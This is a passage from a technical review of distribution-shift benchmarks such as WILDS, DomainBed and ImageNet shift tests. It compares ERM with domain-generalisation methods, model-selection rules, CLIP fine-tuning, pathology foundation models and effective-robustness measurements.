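Treating cameras as domains may cause a more general problem. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, counted the classes that each iWildCam2020 camera recorded. Half the cameras recorded fewer than five of the 182 classes, and none recorded more than 24. A method that makes features look alike at every camera may therefore remove information about the animals as well as the background. Irie and colleagues did not test whether this explains the poor results.

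### How much of the CivilComments gain came from resampling

On CivilComments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Toxic comments are a minority of the training data, and ERM was less accurate on them than on the rest, so Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary model on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. It reached 69.2% without using any information about identities, and the 0.8-point difference from Group DRO is well within the variation between runs. Average accuracy fell from 92.2% to about 90% with either method.

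For Group DRO's 70.0% result, Koh and colleagues divided the comments into four groups, by toxicity and by whether they mentioned Black identity. Sampling equally from these groups, without Group DRO's changing weights, gave 66.2%, so the weights added 3.8 points. Most of that gain only made up for the sampling, which did worse than balancing the labels alone. CORAL and IRM used the same four-way sampling and scored 65.6% and 66.3%, so their penalties made no noticeable difference.

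Resampling is not a general remedy either. Giving every class equal weight on iWildCam2020 lowered ERM's macro F1 from 31.0 to 26.2.

### DomainBed's earlier comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already reported a similar result for older benchmarks. The published version of their study compares ERM with 13 other algorithms on the seven DomainBed datasets. For every algorithm and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. They repeated the study three times and trained 58,000 networks in all. Unlike in the WILDS comparison, they tuned every hyperparameter afresh for each algorithm.

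They also compared three rules for choosing among the trained networks. The scores below are average accuracies over the seven datasets.

| Selection rule | How it works | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Pick the model that does best on held-back data from the training domains | 66.6 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Hold out each training domain in turn, pick the settings that do best on average, then retrain on all of them | 63.2 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
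| Oracle | Pick the model that does best on held-back data from the test domain | 68.7 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the oracle rule for comparison and do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark. They conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point, but in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points under the leave-one-domain-out rule. This lead probably means little, because none of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant, and in the first version of the study, which covered nine algorithms, CORAL's lead under the same rule was 0.1 points.

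The near-ties result partly from the hyperparameter search. Many of the algorithms become ERM when their penalty is zero, so a search that includes very weak penalties can usually find a network about as good as ERM's. Network size mattered more than the algorithm. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average by 3.7 points on the five datasets not derived from MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on new domains depends mainly on the network's original ImageNet accuracy.

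"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", which introduced DomainBed, also questions some of the datasets. It is unclear why a network trained only on realistic images should recognise cartoons, and anyone who needed a cartoon classifier would label some cartoons. The paper suggests medical images from different hospitals as one alternative, and Camelyon17 provides this kind of shift.

### Adding unlabelled data

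One possible reason for the failures on WILDS is that labelled examples from the training domains contain too little information about the new ones. Unlabelled data could help, and it is often available. A hospital without a pathologist's outlines still has plenty of slides, and satellites keep photographing places that nobody has labelled. Sagawa and colleagues tested this idea with the unlabelled examples in WILDS 2.0. They took these examples from the test domains where possible and kept them separate from the examples used for scoring. iWildCam2020 and CivilComments have no unlabelled test-domain data, so they used images from other cameras for the first and additional comments for the second.

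They tested three families of methods:

- **Matching features across domains:** CORAL, and DANN, which trains the features so that a second network cannot tell which domain an example came from.
- **Self-training:** the model labels the new examples itself and then trains on its own answers. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update these answers continually, while Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" fully and then trains a "student" on the teacher's answers.
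- **Self-supervised pretraining:** the network first learns from a task that needs no human labels. SwAV learns to put altered versions of the same image into the same cluster, and masked language modelling learns to fill in missing words.

The study included more than 600 experiments, with each method tuned separately on each dataset. The table compares ERM with whichever other method scored best. The last column shows how ERM performs using the labels of the "unlabelled" examples, where those labels exist.

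| Dataset | ERM | Best method using unlabelled data | ERM with the missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 44.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 91.4 (SwAV) | – |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 58.7 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) | – |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) | 69.4 |
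| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modelling) | 56.4 |

The clear successes are on Camelyon17 and FMoW, where both SwAV and Noisy Student beat ERM. The other methods did worse than ERM on both datasets. FixMatch, for example, scored 71.0% on Camelyon17, 11 points below ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that pseudo-labels that change from the start of training may hurt accuracy, because many of the early ones are presumably wrong.

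Much of the progress on Camelyon17 came from data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of the images. Augmentation alone raised ERM from 70.8% to 82.0%. The alterations included random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining between hospitals. SwAV added another 9.4 points. Augmentation made no difference on PovertyMap, whose satellite images have more than the usual three colour channels, and the study did not use it for text or molecules. This probably limited the methods that depend on augmentation.

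Faulty code probably does not explain the failures. When Sagawa and colleagues used one of the standard shifts in DomainNet, from real photos to sketches, every method they tested except CORAL beat ERM. That success on an older benchmark did not carry over to most of WILDS. ERM also had room to improve on FMoW, where it gained 24 points when it had the true labels for the extra images.

### Choosing which model to test

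Researchers testing a training method produce many candidate models by varying the settings and saving models at different stages of training. In ordinary machine learning, they pick the one that does best on validation data from the same distribution as the test data. Under a distribution shift they have no such data, and a poor choice of model can make a good method look bad.

IRM's advantage over ERM on DomainBed's Colored MNIST depends on the rule for selecting models. With training-domain validation, IRM averaged 52.0% accuracy over the held-out domains and ERM 51.5%. With the oracle rule, IRM reached 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. When colour predicts the label well in the training domains, a network that ignores colour scores lower on validation data from those domains, so training-domain validation tends to discard the models that IRM is meant to produce.

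Results on WILDS and DomainBed differ on whether OOD or ID validation is better for selecting models. WILDS uses an OOD validation set, such as the fourth hospital in Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues found that, for ERM, this gave test scores at least as good as ID validation did. It raised the average on Camelyon17 from 65.8% to 70.3%, but the gain was at most 1.2 points on the other five datasets compared. In DomainBed, ERM scored 3.4 points higher on average with ID validation than with leave-one-domain-out validation. More than half of that difference comes from Colored MNIST.

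Differences between the benchmarks could explain the disagreement. Koh and colleagues note that WILDS datasets tend to have many domains, whereas DomainBed's have a few that can be very unlike each other. Performance on one set of cameras may therefore predict performance on another set better than performance on cartoons predicts performance on sketches. Theory doesn't settle the disagreement. A well-known result bounds the error on a new domain by the error on the training domains plus a measure of how far apart the domains are, which gives some support to ID validation. But Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found that this theory does not tightly explain how well ERM models perform out of domain.

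Selecting models on an OOD validation set can still be unreliable. Irie and colleagues trained models with ERM on iWildCam2020 and saved two from each run, one with the best validation accuracy and one with the best validation macro F1. The models selected for accuracy were more accurate on the validation cameras (66.6% against 64.1%) but not on the test cameras (68.6% against 69.0%), because the validation and test cameras also differ from each other.

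Their results on FMoW cast more doubt on new methods. In their own runs with the standard settings, ERM had a worst-region accuracy of 31.4%. Reducing the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update, from 64 to 20 raised this to 34.4%. A higher learning rate and more frequent checks for the best model brought it to 34.8%. Fish, a method designed for domain shift, had a reported score of 34.6%, compared with 32.3% for the official baseline. Small changes to ERM could therefore produce at least as large a gain. In WILDS 2.0, data augmentation also brought ERM to 34.8%. Fish may still be useful, since it might also gain from these changes, but a comparison with a poorly tuned baseline cannot show that it works.

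### Information about the test domains

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that DomainBed's procedure can also leak information about the test domain. One source is pretraining on labelled ImageNet photos, which is the suspected reason for high scores on the photos in PACS. Several test domains in other datasets also consist of photos.

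To see how much this mattered, they compared two ways of training the same pretrained network. One adjusted only the final layer, so it relied heavily on what the network had learned from ImageNet. The other adjusted the whole network, so it made more use of the training domains. When the test domain in PACS was photos, adjusting only the final layer scored 97.7% and adjusting the whole network scored 97.4%. For sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, the scores were 45.9% and 77.1%. On Office-Home, adjusting only the final layer did better on average, with 67.9% against 65.5%, but this advantage disappeared when the network had learned from ImageNet's images without their labels.

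This is good evidence that ImageNet pretraining accounts for much of the performance on photo-like domains. It is weaker evidence of leakage in a strict sense, because retraining a whole network can also damage features that were already useful. Yu and colleagues say that someone who only wants high accuracy should use the strongest pretraining available. Relying on pretraining is a problem when researchers take the score as a measure of what a method learned from differences between the training domains.

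The other source is oracle selection. A researcher who follows DomainBed's rules can still look at test results before narrowing the range of settings to search. Yu and colleagues recommend scoring each trained model on several test domains, since one choice of settings is less likely to suit them all. They tried this on NICO++, a dataset of photos taken in contexts such as grass, water and dim light. With one test domain, oracle selection beat ID validation by 1.26 points in one half of the dataset and 0.49 in the other. With three test domains, the advantage fell to 0.72 and 0.10.

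They then reran ten algorithms with label-free pretraining and, on the two largest datasets, two test domains at a time. Some rankings changed a lot. Fishr, a recent method, fell from third under the old procedure to eighth with one type of network and sixth with another. RSC, which trains a network while suppressing the features it relies on most, rose from seventh to second with both.

These changes are smaller than they look. With the second type of network, the methods ranked second to seventh all scored between 71.6% and 72.0%, so a few tenths of a point can move a method several places. But SWAD, which averages a network's weights over a stretch of training and doesn't use domain labels, came first every time and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

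### What a null result can mean

Some of the new methods that fail to beat ERM on WILDS do seem to be weak. IRM's score on RxRx1 is less than a third of ERM's, a gap far too large to be due to chance, although faulty estimation of the penalty or poor settings could still be responsible. But the failure of these methods doesn't mean that domain labels are useless, because CORAL was originally designed for cases where unlabelled test data are available, and Group DRO for groups that occur in training.

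The test may also be flawed. If the training domains contain nothing that would help with the new one, every method will fail, and ERM will look as good as any other. ERM can also match other methods if relying on a spurious feature barely hurts its performance on the test data, since a method that removes the feature then has little to gain. The results with full labels on FMoW show that a network can do much better on the later images, but it may not be able to learn to do so from the earlier ones alone.

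Finally, the comparison may be too noisy to detect a real improvement. On Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. With ten runs per method and similar variation in each, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of about 3 points. A method that is 3 or 4 points better could easily go unnoticed, even without any error in choosing the model. On CivilComments, two papers by much the same team report 69.2% and 66.6% for ERM with balanced labels, a difference larger than many of the gains reported for new methods.

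These explanations can all be true at once, and the comparisons so far cannot fully separate them. The comparisons do show that none of the three methods is a dependable replacement for ERM with the networks and tuning that researchers tried. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their negative result in the same way, because nobody can prove that an algorithm fails in every setting. Researchers could learn more by tuning ERM as thoroughly as the other methods, testing on at least one shift where the new method is known to work, and reporting the smallest improvement their comparison could have detected.

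## How large pretrained models perform on WILDS

Most comparisons from 2020 and 2021 changed the training method but kept much the same network. Researchers can now start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge dataset. Scores on at least three WILDS datasets are well above the 2021 baselines, although only Camelyon17 looks close to solved.

The recent scores for iWildCam2020 and FMoW come from *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), which adapted CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. The recent scores for Camelyon17 come from *THUNDER* (Marza, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares 23 pretrained networks on pathology images.

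| Dataset | Metric | 2021 ERM baseline | Recent score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | Macro F1 at new cameras | 31.0 | 38.1 | CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned with SAE-FT | 2026 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy in later years | 32.3 | 42.8 | CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned with SAE-FT | 2026 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy at a new hospital | 70.3 | 98.9 | UNI2-h, a pathology model, with a new linear layer | 2025 |

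The Camelyon17 score is included on the assumption that THUNDER used the official test hospital, which is likely but not certain. The other two scores may not be records, since ViT-B/16 is one of the smaller CLIP networks. Scores on the other seven datasets may have moved by more or less than on these three.

### Ways of fine-tuning CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which turn an image or a caption into a vector of the same length. Pretraining makes the vectors of matching images and captions similar. For a batch of B pairs (xᵢ, tᵢ), with all vectors scaled to length one, the image half of the loss is

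−(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(f(xᵢ)·g(tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(f(xᵢ)·g(tⱼ)/τ) ],

where τ controls how sharply the loss separates the right caption from the wrong ones. The other half does the same with images and captions swapped.

This already gives a classifier if one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a zebra", and picks the class whose caption is closest to the image. The classifier is called zero-shot because it needs no labelled examples of the task. It does badly on both WILDS datasets, with a macro F1 of 11.0 on images from iWildCam2020's new cameras and a worst-region accuracy of 18.7% on FMoW.

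Ordinary fine-tuning adds a linear layer with one output per class, then trains that layer and the image encoder on labelled images. This can degrade what CLIP learned in pretraining. In the ImageNet results that Morelli and colleagues collect, fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet itself from 68.3% to 81.3%, but average accuracy on four shifted versions (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch) fell from 59.5% to 59.1%.

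WiSE-FT tries to keep the benefits of both models by averaging their weights. It keeps a copy of the original weights θ₀, fine-tunes the network to get θ₁, and then sets every weight to

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, it averaged 64.4%.

A model soup applies the same idea to several fine-tuned networks. The researcher fine-tunes one pretrained model repeatedly with different settings, such as learning rates, and averages the resulting weights. In the greedy version, the researcher starts with the network that scores best on the validation data and adds each of the others only if the average doesn't get worse on that data. Averaging weights would ruin most pairs of networks, but it tends to work here because the networks share a starting point and have not moved very far from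 it.

FLYP, short for "fine-tune like you pretrain", changes the loss instead. It turns each label into a caption and continues training both encoders with the contrastive loss above, so it needs no new linear layer. Keeping the pretraining objective is meant to disturb the pretrained features less.

SAE-FT restricts which features fine-tuning may change. Before fine-tuning, it trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each of CLIP's image vectors r as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary W. The coefficients s say how active each direction is, and many directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint. The method then freezes the autoencoder and fine-tunes CLIP with two added penalties. The first is

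‖Δr − WΔs‖²,

where Δr and Δs are the changes in the vector and in its coefficients since pretraining. It discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express. The other penalises any direction that becomes active for an image when it was inactive in the original model. Fine-tuning can therefore make "ladder" count for more in recognising a fire truck, but it pays a price for bringing in something new.

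### Results on wildlife and satellite images

| Method | iWildCam2020, ID | iWildCam2020, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| WiSE-FT, best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | 68.6 | 40.1 |
| L2 penalty on changes to the image vector | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
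| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

The FMoW columns aren't directly comparable because the ID score is average accuracy, while the OOD score is accuracy in the worst region. The gap between them therefore reflects differences in accuracy between regions as well as the effect of time.

Most of the improvement over 2021 comes from ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, which alone raises the score on iWildCam2020 from 31.0 to 35.6 and on FMoW from 32.3% to 40.2%. SAE-FT adds about 2.5 points to each. On iWildCam2020, its score has a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs, and StarFT, another recent method, is one point behind. On FMoW, a plain penalty on the size of the change does equally well. Morelli and colleagues themselves call the gains over direct penalties marginal and put more weight on being able to see which features changed.

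WiSE-FT's large gain on the ImageNet shifts shrinks to 1.9 points on FMoW and becomes a loss on iWildCam2020, which would make sense if the benefit depends on having a good zero-shot model to average with. CaRot, which trains CLIP to match a running average of itself, has the same problem more severely. It beats ordinary fine-tuning by 4.6 points on the ImageNet shifts but scores 6.4 points lower on iWildCam2020 and 13.4 points lower on FMoW. The comparison is slightly inexact because the scores for ordinary fine-tuning, FLYP, CaRot and StarFT come from an earlier study, but differences this large are hard to attribute to details of the set-up.

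Large pretrained models still have plenty of room for improvement. Older networks trained with ERM in 2021 scored higher than fine-tuned CLIP when they had some labels from the later years (48.6% on FMoW) or from additional cameras (44.0 on iWildCam2020). On these two datasets, a few years of better pretraining have so far helped less than labels from later years or more places.

iWildCam2020 also tests a fairly mild shift, because its cameras are randomly assigned to the training and test sets. *WildIng* reports large drops in performance when foundation models are tested on a continent they were not trained on, so a good score on new cameras is weak evidence that a model will work in a new region.

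### LADDER: choosing among classifiers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, used an older network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They doubt that one prediction rule suits every domain. Their method, LADDER, learns one set of features for predicting labels and another for describing the "style" of a domain. It then fits a separate classifier for each training domain, which on FMoW means each year.

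For each new set of images, LADDER measures the distance d_e between the set's distribution of styles and that of each training domain e. It keeps the nearest K domains and weights their classifiers in proportion to exp(−d_e/τ), where τ controls how much more weight the nearest ones get. LADDER needs no labels for the new images but, unlike a standard WILDS model, it needs a batch of them.

| FMoW, five runs each | Average accuracy, OOD | Worst region, OOD | Drop from ID |
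|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 30.7 | 9.1 |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 31.5 | 8.9 |

Adding the drop back gives ID accuracies of about 55.8% for ERM and 59.1% for LADDER, so LADDER's 3.5-point gain on later images comes almost entirely from higher ID accuracy. Equal weights produce most of that gain, and matching styles adds only about half a point. On the official metric, worst-region accuracy, LADDER leads ERM by less than ERM varies between runs, and its 31.5% is no better than the 2021 baseline.

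The iWildCam2020 experiment used 64 training cameras instead of the official 243, so its scores aren't comparable with the others, and Jiang and colleagues give no ID score in their main results. The results still show why WILDS uses macro F1. LADDER raised accuracy from 42.3% to 61.7% but macro F1 only from 11.2 to 11.6, because it made the model much better at identifying common classes but hardly any better at rare ones.

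### Pathology models on Camelyon17

Marza and colleagues used linear probing, which keeps each pretrained network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on the network's features for each patch. Seventeen of the 23 networks were pretrained on pathology images and six on everyday images. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the mean of the accuracy on tumour patches and the accuracy on normal patches. Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when half the patches contain tumour, as in the official splits.

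| Network | Pretraining data | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 350,000 slides from private collections | 98.9 |
| Midnight | 12,000 slides from a public cancer archive (TCGA) | 98.3 |
| Phikon | 6,100 slides from the same archive | 97.8 |
| KEEP | 143,000 pathology images with captions | 97.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | General images with captions | 93.2 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides from private collections | 90.1 |
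| CLIP ViT-B/32 | General images with captions | 83.8 |

Fourteen of the 17 pathology networks scored above 95%. Virchow2 was a surprising exception, because it was trained on more slides than any other network. Its features are probably fine, since a simple vote among the most similar training patches scored 97.6% using them. The linear classifier seems to have been the weak point. When scores are this high, the ranking of the networks may depend more on details like the choice of classifier than on how well the networks were pretrained. Marza and colleagues warn that heavy use of their datasets could lead to saturation.

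The 98.9% is an OOD score only if the test patches came from a hospital not used in training. THUNDER's stated policy is to follow the standard split where one exists. But it lists 302,436 images for Camelyon17, exactly the size of the official training split, whereas its count for the related Patch Camelyon dataset includes the test images. If THUNDER made its own test set from the training split, the test patches would come from the same three hospitals as the training patches, and often from the same slides.

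The confidence intervals offer a partial check. For an accuracy p whose 95% interval extends h on either side, the number of test patches is roughly

n ≈ p(1 − p)(1.96/h)².

CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 83.8%, with an interval from 83.5% to 84.0%. The width of that interval implies a sample of about 83,000 patches, although rounding allows roughly 58,000 to 130,000. The official test set has 85,054 patches, and the official ID validation set has 33,560. This suggests that the score comes from the official test hospital, but a large random sample of the training split would give a similar interval.

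Zero-shot scores avoid much of this problem, since a zero-shot model has learned no labels from any of the hospitals. MICS Lab, which maintains THUNDER, added a leaderboard in October 2025 that includes Camelyon17. KEEP had an F1 score of 89.4 without training on the dataset, CLIP ViT-L/14 had 70.2, and two other pathology models scored lower than CLIP. KEEP's score suggests that a good pathology model can now recognise most tumour patches without labels from any Camelyon17 hospital, although F1 is not quite the same as accuracy.

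The shift still lowers an ordinary network's accuracy. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeats the 2021 ERM baseline on a copy of the dataset with the official split sizes. The network scored 96.6% on new patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

A better test would also use more than one new hospital. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained linear classifiers on one Camelyon17 hospital and tested them on another, for all 20 ordered pairs and eight pretrained models. More labels from the training hospital generally made the predicted probabilities more trustworthy at the new hospital, but tended to make them less trustworthy when the new dataset also defined its labels differently. This fits the view that the hospital shift is now mild for these models.

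Koyun measures discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random normal patch. AUROC can stay high even when a new stain raises every score and the old cut-off misclassifies many patches. A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the official WILDS metric.

### Better models, smaller gaps or familiar data

A model's out-of-distribution (OOD) score can rise because its in-distribution (ID) score rises, because the gap between the two shrinks, or both. If a study reports both scores for each model it compares, readers can subtract OOD from ID to see how much of the gain came from a smaller gap.

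| Change | ID score | OOD score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020: from the 2021 ERM baseline to fine-tuned CLIP | +0.2 | +4.6 | −4.4 |
| iWildCam2020: from fine-tuned CLIP to SAE-FT | +2.4 | +2.5 | −0.1 |
| FMoW, average accuracy: from ERM to LADDER | +3.2 | +3.5 | −0.3 |

On iWildCam2020, switching to CLIP improved performance on new cameras by 4.4 points and left performance on familiar ones about the same. The gain is unlikely to be noise, since the standard deviation of the 2021 OOD score was 1.3. The specialised fine-tuning method then improved both scores by the same amount, so the change of pretrained network seems to have narrowed the gap. CLIP differs from the 2021 network in both architecture and pretraining data.

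FMoW is probably different, because higher ID accuracy could explain all of the improvement. Fine-tuned CLIP has an ID accuracy of 68.6%, about 13 points above the ResNet-50 that Jiang and colleagues trained with ERM, and its worst-region accuracy on later images is about 10 points higher. Marza and colleagues give no separate ID score for Camelyon17, but the 2021 baseline already had an ID accuracy of 93.2%, so even a perfect score would have added less than seven points. If THUNDER did use the official test hospital, most of the improvement must come from a smaller gap between ID and OOD accuracy.

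A small gap between ID and OOD scores does not by itself make a model good. Zero-shot CLIP has no gap on iWildCam2020 but is useless there. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 has a smaller gap than SAE-FT (7.8 points versus 11.5) because its ID score is much lower.

Neither number indicates whether the model had seen similar data before. CLIP's poor zero-shot scores suggest that it didn't learn the WILDS labels in pretraining, but it may still have trained on many wildlife and satellite images. Pretraining on similar data does help in pathology, where KEEP beats the larger CLIP network by 19 points without any training on the task and by 4 points with a linear classifier.

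A pretrained model can score well on Camelyon17 without having seen the test slides. Midnight and Phikon were trained only on TCGA, according to THUNDER's list of sources, and still score about 98%. For models trained on private collections, outsiders cannot check whether the test slides were included. Either way, a model pretrained on slides from many laboratories has seen a much wider range of stains than the three hospitals in the WILDS training set provide. This is an excellent solution for a hospital that just wants accurate predictions, but it means that Camelyon17 no longer tests whether a model can generalise from three hospitals to a new one. Only experiments that control the pretraining data can show how much of the gain depends on having similar slides in that data.

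Differences in stain may not fully explain the models' scores on Camelyon17. When Marza and colleagues randomly altered the stain colours of images from many datasets, CLIP ViT-B/32's features barely changed, with an average similarity of 0.98 to the originals, compared with 0.84 for UNI, the predecessor of UNI2-h. Yet UNI scored 97.2% on Camelyon17, while CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 83.8%. Features that are unaffected by stain are of little use if they don't distinguish tumour from normal tissue, and a linear classifier can learn to disregard stain when the features encode it separately.

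Comparison with an old baseline can also overstate the benefit of pretraining. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, found that well-tuned supervised models often match foundation models built for a particular field, including satellite imaging. THUNDER includes no network trained from scratch on Camelyon17 for comparison. The best pathology model beats SwAV's 91.4% in WILDS 2.0 by 7.5 points, compared with 28.6 points over the original baseline.

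### Public text and code

For Py150, Amazon and CivilComments, the concern is more direct, because the test examples themselves were on the public internet. The Python files in Py150 come from public repositories, which are also used to train code models, so many current models have likely seen some of them. Language models are trained on large amounts of web text, which could plausibly include the Amazon reviews and the comments in CivilComments. This evidence is circumstantial, and showing that a particular model was trained on the examples would require searching its training data or testing whether it can reproduce them.

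The effect would also differ between the datasets. In Py150, the label is the next token of the file, so a model that has memorised the file has also memorised the labels. A model that has memorised an Amazon review has memorised its star rating only if the rating was stored with the text. A CivilComments label records whether people judged a comment toxic, which isn't part of the comment, so a model could have been trained on every comment in the test set without seeing the labels. It might still have learned how people on that site write about different identities.

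A high score from a current model would be hardest to interpret on Py150. The split by repository was meant to ensure the test code was new to the model, but pretraining on public code can undo that without breaking the benchmark's rules. One remedy is to test on repositories created after the model's training data were collected. Such a test set would need regular replacement, and its scores would not be comparable with those from 2021 unless someone reran the old models on it.

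## Testing hundreds of models on standard and shifted test sets

On iWildCam2020, fine-tuned CLIP had almost the same ID score as the 2021 baseline and a higher OOD score, so the gap had clearly narrowed. More often both scores rise together. The gap is then hard to interpret, because it tends to change with accuracy even when nobody has done anything about the shift. One solution is to test many models and find the typical OOD score for each ID score. On some benchmarks, the ID score predicts the OOD score so closely that the OOD test seems to add almost no information, which is an argument for retiring those benchmarks.

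### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues applied this method to ImageNet. They tested each model on the standard test set and a shifted one, then plotted its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical. They fit a line through the standard models, those trained only on the usual ImageNet training set without any robustness technique. Before fitting, they converted each accuracy p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because accuracy is bounded between 0% and 100% and a straight line fits the raw percentages less well.

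Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

For example, suppose a shift halves the odds of a correct answer for every standard model. Plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy in log-odds then gives a straight line with a slope of 1. A standard network with 75% ID accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so its OOD odds are 1.5 to 1, which is an accuracy of 60%.

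| Model | ID | OOD | OOD predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Change in OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 75.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 | – |
| Larger network | 80.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 | +6.7 |
| Original with technique A | 75.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Original with technique B | 60.0 | 47.0 | 42.9 | +4.1 | −13.0 |
| Original, guessing at random half the time | 37.5 | 30.0 | 23.1 | +6.9 | −30.0 |

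The larger network gains 6.7 points of OOD accuracy but has no effective robustness, since any standard model with 80% ID accuracy would do as well. Yet its gap is smaller than the original's (13.3 points against 15), so a shrinking gap doesn't prove progress on the shift itself. Technique A gains less OOD accuracy, but higher ID accuracy cannot explain its gain.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be inaccurate. Technique B has slightly more of it than A but does worse on both tests, and the random guesser has the most of all. (*Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), points out this loophole, in which mixing a model's answers with random ones lifts it above the line.) Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique produces, and want a useful technique to score above zero on both. For someone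 who only needs a model for the shifted data, the larger network is the better choice.

### Synthetic and natural shifts on ImageNet

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 trained with a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data than usual. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and frames from two video collections. The synthetic shifts included adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes computed to make a network fail, and corruptions like those in ImageNet-C.

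For standard models, the line accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most of the robustness techniques left models on or near the line. Some worked on the synthetic shifts they were designed for, but the gains rarely carried over to other shifts. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only about 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.06 with that on ObjectNet. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

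"Little transfer" describes some natural shifts better than others. Robustness to corruptions had correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with robustness on the two sets of video frames. But even a fairly high correlation may not help a developer much. Robustness to brightness changes was among the better predictors of robustness on ImageNetV2, yet models trained on images with altered brightness gained no substantial robustness there.

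Adversarial training, which trains a network on such attacks, is a real example of technique B. It made predictions more stable between neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the video sets. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way had OOD accuracy 8.5 points lower, on average, than those trained without it.

The main exception to the negative results was training on more data. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and one pretrained on a billion Instagram photos had 1.5. These gains are small for so much data, and they weren't reliable. A network trained on 300 million images collected by Google had an effective robustness of −0.2. The number of images alone doesn't seem to matter. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy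 fell but the networks stayed on the line. Removing whole classes had the same result. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter more.

ImageNet-A follows a different pattern because it contains only photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Selecting images that one network misclassifies therefore produces a test that is very hard for that network and earlier ones, but not necessarily for later ones.

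### Augmentation on renditions and real blur

*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes the conclusion that synthetic techniques don't help with natural shifts. It tests several kinds of data augmentation on four new datasets. One method, AugMix, combines simple edits of a training image. Another, DeepAugment, passes the image through an image-processing network whose weights and internal signals are randomly distorted, which changes the textures but usually leaves the object recognisable.

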